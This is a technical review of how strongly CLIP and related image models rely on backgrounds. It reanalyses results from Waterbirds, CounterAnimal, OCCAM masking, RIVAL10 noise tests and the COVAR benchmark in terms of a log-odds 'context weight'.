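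ImageNet-9 results for CLIP-style models support the same conclusion. The encoder tested in *LeVLJEPA* has a log-odds gap of 0.91 between same-class and random backgrounds. This is closer to the gap for the networks trained on nine classes than to the gap for those trained on all of ImageNet, although the classifier on top of the encoder also affects the result.

An average over random backgrounds understates how badly a particular background can mislead a network. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. One insect background made a ResNet-50 classify about half of the non-insect objects as insects. The network also relied on helpful backgrounds. It classified about 35% of the test images correctly with their original backgrounds but incorrectly with random ones.

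### Waterbirds without training on Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) used Waterbirds to study networks trained on its biased images. A zero-shot model such as CLIP isn't trained on those images, so if it uses the land or water background, it must have learned to do so in pretraining.

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested three zero-shot models on the 5,794 Waterbirds test images: OpenAI's CLIP, their own reproduction of CLIP trained on a smaller collection, and CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million image–caption pairs.

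| Model | Bird | Usual background | Other background | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million pairs | Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% | 18.2 | 1.17 |
| | Landbirds | 99.1% | 90.5% | 8.6 | 2.45 |
| Reproduction of CLIP | Waterbirds | 80.2% | 48.1% | 32.1 | 1.47 |
| | Landbirds | 71.7% | 38.8% | 32.9 | 1.39 |
| CLIPpy, 12 million pairs | Waterbirds | 76.9% | 74.9% | 2.0 | 0.11 |
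| | Landbirds | 84.1% | 80.0% | 4.1 | 0.28 |

OpenAI's CLIP looks much more robust than the reproduction when measured in percentage points. In log-odds, it is slightly more robust on waterbirds and clearly less robust on landbirds, so there is no sign that the larger training collection lowered the context weight. The landbird figure is imprecise because small changes in accuracy near 99% are large changes in log-odds.

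CLIPpy was far less sensitive to the background than OpenAI's CLIP, despite training on only about 3% as many image-text pairs. It was worse at recognising objects in general, scoring 45.3% on ImageNet against 65.5% for OpenAI's model. So a model can rely little on context without training on web-scale data.

CLIPpy differs from CLIP in more than the amount of training data, so the comparison does not show that less data helps. Its image network started from DINO, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and its text network started from a pretrained sentence encoder. CLIPpy also combines information across the image differently. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. CLIP summarises the patches with one extra list, which can draw on the whole image, whereas CLIPpy takes the largest number at each position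 across the patches' lists. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that taking the largest numbers focuses training on the part of the image that best matches the caption.

The last change made CLIPpy much better at locating objects. Its score for overlap between predicted and true regions was 50.8% with the largest-value method and 4.0% with CLIP's usual summary. Ranasinghe and colleagues did not repeat the Waterbirds test with each change removed, so the cause of CLIPpy's low sensitivity is uncertain. A change in how the network learns seems more likely than anything about its 12 million captions.

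### Removing the background with a mask

Swapping backgrounds compares a helpful setting with a misleading one. Another approach is to remove the setting altogether. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, do this with a method called OCCAM, which has four steps:

1. A segmentation model, a program that outlines the separate things in an image, produces a mask for each one.
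2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image around what remains, and enlarges the crop to full size.
3. CLIP classifies each of these cut-outs.
4. OCCAM keeps the cut-out for which CLIP gives the highest probability to the correct class, and uses CLIP's answer for it.

The last step uses the true label, which a classifier in practical use would not have. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore use this version to measure how well CLIP could do using only the object. They applied it to two of OpenAI's CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image network and one with a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14.

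| Test | CLIP network | Whole image | Object only | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 92.5% | 19.6 | 1.52 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 83.6% | 96.0% | 12.4 | 1.55 |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 3.3 | 0.56 |

On Waterbirds, masking the background gives both networks nearly equal gains in log-odds, which are not in the paper. The smaller network looks more dependent on the background because it gains many more percentage points of accuracy. In the toy model, the worst group scores a − b and the masked bird scores a, so the log-odds gain estimates b, the background evidence. This is about 1.5 for both networks, while a, the object evidence, rises from 2.5 in the smaller network to 3.2 in the larger one. The larger network resists misleading backgrounds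 better because it recognises birds better. On ImageNet-9, the larger network gains more from masking than the smaller one.

An estimate of 1.5 for CLIP is also high. The same calculation gave about 1.7 for the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds images in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. CLIP never trained on those composite images, but land and water backgrounds seem to affect its answers almost as much.

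Using the true label to choose masks could inflate these results. Waterbirds has only two classes, so if an image yields ten cut-outs and a classifier guesses at random on each, at least one will almost certainly favour the right answer. On UrbanCars, a similar two-class test that places cars in city or country scenes, choosing masks by the label raised the worst-group accuracy of both CLIP networks to 100%, from 64.8% and 87.2%. When Rubinstein and colleagues instead chose the masks for ViT-L/14 without the label, by picking the cut-out on which five CLIP models were most certain, its worst-group accuracy was 95.2%.

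For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, two checks suggest that the inflation is small. Accuracy with the true outlines of the birds was 96.7%, slightly higher than with the masks chosen using the label. In a random sample of 100 images, only five of the chosen masks showed something other than the bird. The paper has no such check for ResNet-50. If its accuracy with true outlines were 90% instead of 92.5%, its context weight would be 1.21, and the larger network would depend more on context than ResNet-50 does.

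Choosing the masks without the label reduced ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.8%. This drop mostly reflects the difficulty of finding the bird among the cut-outs, so it is a poor measure of how much the background matters. With a weaker outlining method, ResNet-50 rose only to 83.3% and ViT-L/14 to 92.1%, gains of 0.62 and 0.83. These values are lower, but the larger network again shows no reduction in context weight.

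OCCAM probably overstates how much both networks rely on context, because it enlarges the object as well as removing the background. A bird that fills the frame is easier to recognise than a small one against any background. This matters less for the comparison between the two networks, unless one benefits more from the enlargement. Both were trained on OpenAI's dataset, so the comparison shows the effect of a different, larger network, but not of broader data.

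### Unlikely places in ImageNet-D

Birds on land and birds on water are both common in web photographs, so a model could do well on Waterbirds because its training data covered these combinations, yet still fail on rarer ones. ImageNet-D, the computer-generated test that Tu and colleagues also used, includes some rarer combinations. Its background images show objects from 113 ImageNet classes in unexpected settings, such as plates in a swimming pool.

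Rubinstein and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 17.6% on these images. Masking raised its score to 68.0% with the label and 60.4% without it. The gain with the label is 2.30 in log-odds, compared with 1.55 on Waterbirds. Pair coverage would produce this pattern, because a model that had learned common combinations of object and background as special cases would have learned nothing that helps with an unusual one, such as plates in a pool.

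However, how the test was built probably explains much of CLIP's low score. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP does far worse when the wrong answers are its own most confident mistakes. SigLIP, which also learns from web captions, scored 59.4% without masks and 78.5% with them, a gain of only 0.91. LLaVA 1.5, an assistant that connects a CLIP image network to a language model, scored 73.3% without masks. It would be unlikely to score that high if CLIP's image network could not recognise a plate in a pool. A fair test of pair coverage would need images and answer choices selected without using any model's failures, and common and rare pairs that are equally hard in other respects.

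### How CounterAnimal sorts its photographs

Edited and generated pictures look strange, and a model may fail on them because of the editing rather than the background. CounterAnimal, a dataset by Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by using ordinary photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. However, its photographs show different individual animals in the two settings.

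Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal. They removed photographs with wrong labels, several kinds of animal or a largely hidden animal, and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand as water, snow, grass, sky, road and so on. They then tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on every combination of animal and background. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal kept, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group.

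This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For example, the model used to select the photographs recognised 88% of vultures against the sky (easy) and 42% of those in trees (hard). It recognised 57% of dung beetles on earth (easy) and 17% of those in a person's hand (hard).

The table gives results for CLIP models with different networks and training data. The letters in a network's name indicate its size, from B (the smallest here) through L, H and G to bigG. The number is the width of its patches in pixels.

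| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M (the selecting model) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 0.91 |
| | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.88 |
| | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 0.73 |
| | DataComp-1B, filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 0.82 |
| | DFN-2B, filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 0.86 |
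| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 0.90 |
| | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.86 |
| | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 0.90 |
| | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 0.74 |
| | DFN-2B, filtered | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 0.86 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 0.79 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 0.87 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.75 |

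### More data, filtered data and larger networks

Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B narrowed the gap by less than two points for ViT-L/14, as it did for ViT-B/16. Even this small benefit may be an overestimate, because the LAION-400M models were trained on the same data as the selecting model and may share some of its mistakes.

Results for DataComp, another web collection, show that the gap in points can be misleading. A ViT-B/32 trained on a subset of 14 million images scored 25.9% on the easy group and 11.7% on the hard group, a gap of 14.3 points. The same kind of network trained on the full collection scored 76.0% and 53.7%, a gap of 22.2 points. The wider gap doesn't show that the network trained on more data is less robust, because it was much better at recognising animals in both groups and the gap in log-odds barely changed, from 0.98 to 1.00.

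Filtered collections have clearly smaller gaps in points. With ViT-L/14, changing from LAION-2B to DFN-2B reduces the gap from 16.0 to 10.2 points, but the log-odds gap stays at 0.86. Changing to DataComp-1B reduces the log-odds gap to 0.74. OpenAI's collection has the smallest log-odds gap of the five when the model is ViT-B/16, but is tied for the largest when the model is ViT-L/14. These results give no consistent ranking of the collections by context weight.

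The effect of network size is the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the advantage of larger networks also holds when they measure effective robustness. But on LAION-2B, the gap halves in points while falling by only about 15% in log-odds, as the toy model showed, and the value for ViT-G/14, the second-largest network, is almost back to that for ViT-B/16.

Even this modest fall depends on how the test is scored. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's 80 wordings for the class descriptions, instead of only "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. The gap for the same ViT-B/16 network on LAION-2B then fell from 20.0 to 15.9 points. In log-odds it was 0.72, compared with 0.71 for ViT-H/14 and 0.70 for ViT-G/14. If every photograph counts equally, instead of every animal, the gap is 1.05 for ViT-B/16 and 1.02 for ViT-bigG/14. If an answer counts as right when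 the correct animal is among the model's top five guesses, the gaps are 0.61, 0.45, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.42 from the smallest network to the largest, with no steady trend.

CounterAnimal provides good evidence that larger networks lose less accuracy on the hard group, but only weak evidence that they rely less on the background.

### Why ImageNet classifiers seem more robust

Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which had smaller gaps than many CLIP models. ConvNeXt-L, the best of them, scored 89.1% on the easy group and 81.5% on the hard group. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet had a gap of 10.0 points, half the gap of the same network trained with CLIP's method on LAION-2B. This is the opposite of the usual finding that CLIP is more robust.

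One objection to CounterAnimal is that its animals and backgrounds were selected because a CLIP model performed poorly on them, so other CLIP models are likely to perform poorly on them too. To check this, Wang and colleagues built a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, in the same way, but used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for the selection.

| Model | CounterAnimal, points | CounterAnimal, log-odds | CounterAnimal-I, points | CounterAnimal-I, log-odds |
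|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 0.81 | 27.7 | 1.31 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 0.63 | 18.4 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 0.62 | 12.7 | 0.96 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 0.88 | 16.5 | 0.70 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 14.4 | 0.86 | 14.6 | 0.83 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 | 0.75 | 12.4 | 0.80 |

With ViT-B/16, the ImageNet model is more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal but less robust on CounterAnimal-I, so neither dataset can show which kind of model is more robust in general. The apparent benefit of size also disappears on CounterAnimal-I, where the gap in log-odds for models trained on LAION-2B is 0.70 for ViT-B/16 and 0.80 for ViT-bigG/14.

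Wang and colleagues conclude from the reversal that the two kinds of model learn different shortcuts because their training data differs. The selected backgrounds partly support this. The hard background for ostriches is water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I. For bramblings (a kind of finch), it is sky in CounterAnimal and water in CounterAnimal-I. If Wang and colleagues are right, a model's weak points depend on the pairs in its training data, as the pair-coverage explanation predicts.

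But the reversal would also occur without any such difference. If a model confused the animals in one group with a similar species for reasons unrelated to the background, the selection method would still label that group's background as hard, and other models with the same training data would tend to make the same mistake. A difficulty shared by all models is more likely for animals where both datasets chose the same pair of backgrounds, such as vultures in the sky and in trees.

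To check whether the hard backgrounds are rare in CLIP's training data, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, for each animal and counted the backgrounds among the top 100 results. Of the 44 animals with listed counts, 36 appeared more often on the easy background, seven appeared more often on the hard one, and one appeared equally often on both. Snow is the easy background for both polar bears and Arctic foxes. For polar bears, 17 results showed snow and one showed grass. For Arctic foxes, 23 showed snow and 26 showed grass.

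The counts predict the direction of the accuracy gap fairly well, but they predict its size poorly. African hunting dogs appeared on grass in 78 results and with trees in only three, and a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B recognised 96% of the dogs on grass and 85% of those with trees. Water snakes appeared almost equally often in water (34) and on the ground (29), but accuracy fell from 72% in water to 16% on the ground. One plausible reason is that the name "water snake" describes the setting as well as the animal, so water in an image matches the text whether or not the snake does. A model that compares images with class names can use this cue even when its training data covers both settings equally.

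Wang and colleagues also tested two assistants that combine a CLIP image network with a language model. Each assistant chose one of 20 easily confused classes for every photograph. MiniGPT4 scored 48.0% on the easy group and 39.7% on the hard group, and LLaVA 1.5 scored 40.1% and 30.1%. These gaps of 8.3 and 10.0 points are smaller than the 14.3-point gap for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on the same task. The gaps in log-odds are also smaller, at 0.34 and 0.44 compared with 0.90.

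This is weak evidence that a language model reduces the use of context, because the assistants were much less accurate than CLIP, and random errors shrink the gap on either scale. CLIP scored 86.4% and 72.1% on this task. If a language model randomly made half of CLIP's correct answers wrong, the scores would fall to 43.2% and 36.1% and the gap would fall to 0.30 in log-odds, even though the image network used the background exactly as before.

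### How much of the gap comes from the background

The two groups of photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and may be partly behind branches. An otter in the water may show little more than its head. If the hard photographs would be hard on any background, the gap does not measure how much weight a model gives to context.

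Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by applying OCCAM to both groups. If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should leave the groups equally easy. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained when the model could see only the animal. Choosing the masks without the true label left a gap of 8.8 points, so the label matters much less here than on Waterbirds.

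Rubinstein and colleagues repeated the test for all the CLIP models in Wang and colleagues' study, and every gap stayed above five points. They conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify, and that the background contributes but is perhaps not the main factor.

Imperfect masks could account for some of the remaining gap. A cut-out still shows the animal's pose, and its outline can reveal part of the setting, such as the waterline across a swimming otter. With the weaker outlining method, the gap for ViT-L/14 fell only to 12.7 points. For a version of CLIP that receives the mask along with the whole photograph, the gap fell from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is weak evidence about the effect of removing backgrounds, because the background was still there.

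The remaining gap also affects the comparison between small and large networks. If the hard animals are harder in themselves, the gap in log-odds is 2b plus a term for that difficulty. If that term accounted for half of ViT-B/16's gap of 0.88 on LAION-2B and was the same for ViT-bigG/14, the part due to the background would fall from 0.44 to 0.31, a reduction of about 30% instead of 15%. Photographs that are hard for other reasons could therefore partly hide a real decrease in context weight, although the alternative ways of scoring the test, which show little or no decrease, would still be evidence against one.

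The masking results also give some evidence for a lower context weight. The gap was about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on a filtered collection of five billion images, both with and without the background. Taken at face value, the background contributed almost nothing to these two models' gaps, whereas it contributed up to 6.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The first two models were trained on filtered data, and the ViT-H/14 is also larger, so either filtering or size might have reduced their use of context.

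Alternatively, grey cut-outs may harm recognition more in the hard group, where animals may be smaller or partly hidden and harder to outline. That would widen the gap and offset any benefit from removing a misleading background. Testing this would require the same animals on several backgrounds, or a method that leaves the photograph intact, such as attribution, which researchers have also applied to CounterAnimal.

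## Which parts of the image drive the prediction

In principle, attribution could measure context weight directly by estimating how much the background contributed to the model's answer. In the toy model, a cow on a beach scores a − b, so a perfect attribution method would assign a to the cow's pixels and −b to the beach.

Most attribution results, however, are reported as shares of the total, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In the toy model's starting case (a = 1, b = 0.5), the background contributes 0.5 of a total of 1.5 on a typical photograph, or 33%. Lowering the context weight to 0.2 cuts the background's share to 0.2/1.2, or 17%. Raising the object evidence to 2.5 and leaving the context weight at 0.5 also cuts the share to 17% (0.5/3.0), although the absolute contributions are different.

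### Noise on the object or the background

An early and simple approach was to corrupt one region of the image and measure how much accuracy fell. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built the RIVAL10 dataset for this purpose. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, bird and truck, and paid workers outlined the object in each. Moayeri and colleagues added random noise either to the object or to everything else, at seven strengths, with ten repetitions of each on about 5,000 test images.

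Their main measure is relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). If A_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, A_obj the accuracy with noise on the object, and m the average of the two, then

RFS = (A_bg − A_obj) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m))

The denominator is the largest possible gap for that average, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A model that scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

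Contrastive training teaches a model to represent matching inputs similarly and other inputs differently. Models trained this way, including CLIP and SimCLR, tended to have a lower RFS. SimCLR learns from pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, without labels or captions. Of all the groups, only networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading pixel changes had a lower RFS than SimCLR. SimCLR was trained only on ImageNet photographs, so web data cannot explain its low RFS.

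Among vision transformers trained without contrastive learning, those pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet had a much higher RFS than DeiTs, which were trained only on the standard version. This difference would fit with broader data lowering the context weight, but Moayeri and colleagues suggest another cause, the heavy image alterations used in training DeiTs. CLIP also counts against the broad-data explanation, because its RFS was relatively low even though it had the broadest training data of any model in the study.

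A low RFS does not necessarily mean a high context weight. Suppose a second model also scores 90% with a noisy background but 80% with a noisy object. Background noise affects it no more than the first model, but its RFS is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 instead of 0.5 because it recognises noisy objects better. The final layer can also affect how much a model uses context. Moayeri and colleagues fitted a new final layer to each network using RIVAL10's training photographs and left CLIP's zero-shot classification to future work. If most ships in those photographs are on water, the new layer can learn to use the water whatever the network learned in pretraining.

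Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) did include zero-shot models in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They used the internal units of an ImageNet network to find five visual features for each of the 1,000 classes, and asked workers whether each feature belonged to the object. Workers judged that 630 of the 5,000 features belonged to something else, such as a separate object or the background. Mountains, for instance, are a misleading cue for the Alpine ibex but an essential one for "volcano". Singla and colleagues then tested 42 models by adding noise to the regions showing these features, and found zero-shot CLIP transformers "highly susceptible to spurious features". The final layer therefore probably does not fully explain CLIP's result on RIVAL10.

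Moayeri and colleagues also compared their noise test with Grad-CAM, a common attribution method that uses a network's gradients to draw a heat map of influential regions. The heat maps overlapped with the objects about equally for all the models, even though the models' RFS differed widely. So a Grad-CAM heat map that falls on the object is poor evidence that a model ignores the background.

### Blocking regions inside CLIP

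Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, introduced a more accurate method for CLIP, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). It works on a vision transformer's patches, 196 of them for a ViT-B/16:

1. CCI takes the list of numbers that CLIP computes for each patch and sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar lists. One cluster might cover a bird's body and another the water.
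2. For each cluster, it blocks attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between patches and into its summary of the image. The summary then forms without those patches.
3. It measures the fall in similarity between the image and the class name, Δs = s − s′, where s is the original similarity and s′ the similarity with the cluster blocked.
4. It divides each cluster's fall by the sum of the falls for all clusters, and draws the results as a heat map.

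To classify a mistake, Agarwal and colleagues draw the heat map for the wrong class that CLIP chose. They use a segmentation model to outline the objects, including any distracting ones. The mistake counts as object-driven if the heat map overlaps more with the objects than with the background, and as background-driven if it overlaps more with the background. For object-driven mistakes, they then use the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the right and wrong classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a kind of gibbon) do.

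The fourth step converts absolute contributions into shares. Researchers could estimate context weight by comparing the drops from step 3 across models, but the published results are only shares and error counts.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the heat maps with deletion and insertion tests. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time for 100 steps, and records CLIP's accuracy at each step. If the map is right, accuracy collapses quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion reveals the highest-ranked pixels on a blank canvas, so a larger area is better. These are the results on ImageNet:

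| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Grad-ECLIP, the strongest earlier method | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CCI is clearly better than Grad-CAM at finding pixels that matter. But a photograph that CLIP misclassifies from the start adds almost nothing to a deletion curve based on accuracy, so the test mainly evaluates maps for images that CLIP classifies correctly, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use CCI mainly to explain misclassifications.

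### The errors on CounterAnimal

Agarwal and colleagues found that a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The rate of background-driven misclassification was 6.23% for the easy group and 7.26% for the hard group.

Agarwal and colleagues define this figure as the "fraction of background-driven errors", which most naturally means a share of errors rather than of all images. Their 60.4% figure for confusions between similar-looking classes on CounterAnimal must also be a share of errors of some kind, because CLIP got fewer than half of the photographs wrong. On this reading, background-driven errors make up 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. They therefore account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates between the two groups, or about a tenth. If the figures were instead shares of all images,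 background-driven errors would account for 1.0 point, which would hardly change the conclusion.

This is a much smaller role for the background than the masking experiments suggest. When OCCAM removed the background for a larger CLIP model, the accuracy gap fell by more than 40%. The two results come from different models, and the two methods also measure different things.

In one mistake that Agarwal and colleagues illustrate, CLIP labels a jaguar as a cheetah. Suppose the animal's pixels add 3.2 to the "jaguar" score and 3.0 to the "cheetah" score, while the grass adds nothing to "jaguar" and 0.5 to "cheetah". "Cheetah" then wins by 3.5 to 3.2. The animal supplies 86% of the winning score, so the heat map for "cheetah" falls mostly on the animal. The mistake therefore counts as object-driven, even though CLIP would have answered "jaguar" without the grass.

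CCI explains why an image resembles the chosen class, but not why CLIP scored that class higher than the correct one. That would require a map of the difference between the two scores. The most common errors on CounterAnimal are confusions between similar animals, where even a small effect from the background could change the answer. The share of errors attributed to the background therefore probably underestimates how often the background matters. It still supports Rubinstein and colleagues' conclusion that much of the gap comes from something else.

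### Larger networks and curated data on COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built a test set, COVAR, in which the same object appears on many backgrounds. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place every object in 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track, a living room and a snowy landscape, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered versions of each image, for example by rotating it or shrinking the object, bringing the total to 396,000.

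OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Its accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (a bird of fast streams). Mostly the same classes were affected in other CLIP models, with exceptions such as barn spiders, for which accuracy fell by about 20 points with ViT-B/16 and 80 with ViT-B/32.

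Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models, and the table shows ten of them. The share of images is the share of errors multiplied by the model's error rate.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of images | Share of errors when objects are smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 35.5% |
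| | ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 33.8% |
| | ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| OpenAI's collection | ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| | ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 30.1% |
| DataComp-1B, filtered | ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 50.7% |
| | ViT-B/16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 30.5% |
| | ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 30.2% |
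| DFN-2B, filtered | ViT-L/14 | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4% | 29.6% |

If larger networks gave less weight to context, they should make fewer background-driven errors. Among the LAION-2B models, accuracy rises from 59.7% to 61.6% with size, but the proportion of images with such an error stays between 6.5% and 6.8%. A gain of 1.9 points is small, so a real change could be hard to see. OpenAI's models provide a better comparison. Accuracy rises by 8.6 points from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, while background-driven errors stay at 7.3% to 7.5% of images. Nearly all the improvement came from mistakes that CCI does not blame on the background. (A ViT-L/14 that takes in images at a higher resolution did somewhat better, at 6.5%.)

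Stronger object evidence should also reduce background-driven errors, so neither account of larger networks easily explains the flat figures. They are less of a problem if CCI counts an error as a look-alike confusion when the background only narrowly changed the prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models trained on curated data, such as DataComp-1B, rely less on backgrounds, and they repeat this on a 2026 conference poster, comparing against LAION. Their results give the claim limited support. For ViT-L/14, the only network they tested with both training sets, the background-driven share of errors is 15.7% with DataComp and 16.9% with LAION-2B. The DataComp figure is lower on seven of COVAR's eight subsets and equal on the other, but these are not independent tests, because all the subsets are altered copies of the same photographs.

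The ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp does far worse than the one trained on OpenAI's collection, with 23.6% against 14.0%. The DataComp model takes slightly larger images, 256 pixels wide instead of 224, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap. If curation helped in general, the benefit should appear in both networks.

The claim that smaller patches reduce background reliance has the same weakness. It holds for models trained on DataComp, where moving from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches cuts the share from 23.6% to 14.2%, and Moayeri and colleagues found a similar effect on RIVAL10. But with OpenAI's data, the model with larger patches has the lower share on every subset except the one with smaller objects.

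Shares of errors can also mislead when models differ in accuracy. The background drives 16.5% of errors for SigLIP with 16-pixel patches and 19.8% for a SigLIP2 model with the same patch size but higher resolution. SigLIP2's share is higher mainly because it makes fewer errors overall. Background-driven errors occur on almost the same proportion of images, 7.0% for SigLIP and 7.1% for SigLIP2.

### Smaller objects

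The largest change on COVAR came from making the object smaller. Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to extend the scene around each object, on canvases up to eight times the original size. For the LAION-2B ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 30.1%. Background-driven errors rose from 16.9% to 35.5% of all errors, and from 6.8% to 24.8% of all images. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but labelled it "freight car" when the elephant took up less of the image.

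The toy model would predict this even if the context weight stayed the same. A small elephant gives the network less detail, so a falls. A background that was too weak to change the answer now decides it, and the extra scenery may also add to the background's influence. The larger model is slightly less affected, with the proportion of affected images falling from 24.8% for ViT-L/14 to 21.7% for ViT-bigG/14. Better recognition of small objects could explain this drop as easily as a lower context weight.

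Part of the rise may come from the measurement. A ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel image into only 49 patches, and a small elephant might occupy two or three of them, along with some of the track. A heat map made of whole patches would then overlap with the background even if CLIP were responding to the elephant.

For the same LAION-2B ViT-L/14, viewpoint changes cut accuracy almost as much as shrinking did, to 32.2%, but the background-driven share stayed at 17.1%. So low accuracy does not by itself raise the background-driven share.

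### Correct answers and edited pictures

CCI's counts cover only errors, but a model can also be right because of the background. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel that CLIP named correctly while the heat map covered the surrounding water. The table omits such cases, although they reflect the same reliance on context as the errors. A model could raise its accuracy on COVAR by learning more helpful background associations, and the count of background-driven errors would not show this.

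COVAR's pictures are also edited. In one study, 41 participants rated how well the edits preserved the object, giving an average of 4.86 out of 5. But an edit can keep a zebra recognisable and still change its lighting, edges or fine texture, and a network may respond to those changes. The 23.8-point fall is measured between untouched photographs and edited pictures, so it includes any harm from the editing itself. Comparing edited pictures with each other, such as bullfrogs in a swamp with bullfrogs in a desert, would remove most of this effect, as comparing the two sets of pasted objects in ImageNet-9 does.

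Because every class appears on every background, COVAR contains 660 pairs of object and setting, from common ones (an Arabian camel in a desert) to some that must be very rare (a dishwasher in the ocean). Agarwal and colleagues also list the answers CLIP gives most often for each setting. For railway tracks, these include "bullet train" and "freight car", which are not among COVAR's 33 classes and so are always wrong. They suggest that CLIP learned this association from web images in which tracks and trains appear together. One could test pair coverage by comparing each pair's error rate with its frequency in the training data, but they did not count the pairs.

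### Disagreement between methods and leakage between patches

Attribution methods can differ widely in how much importance they assign to the background for the same misclassified images. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* compares CCI with TextSpan, which breaks CLIP's image embedding into parts that text can describe. On misclassified Waterbirds images, CCI assigns 16.4% of the importance to the background and TextSpan assigns 4.2%. Agarwal and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that CCI is better at detecting reliance on the background. That may be true, but a higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. Even 16.4% looks low compared with the OCCAM result, in which masking the background removed about three quarters of CLIP ViT-L/14's worst-group errors.

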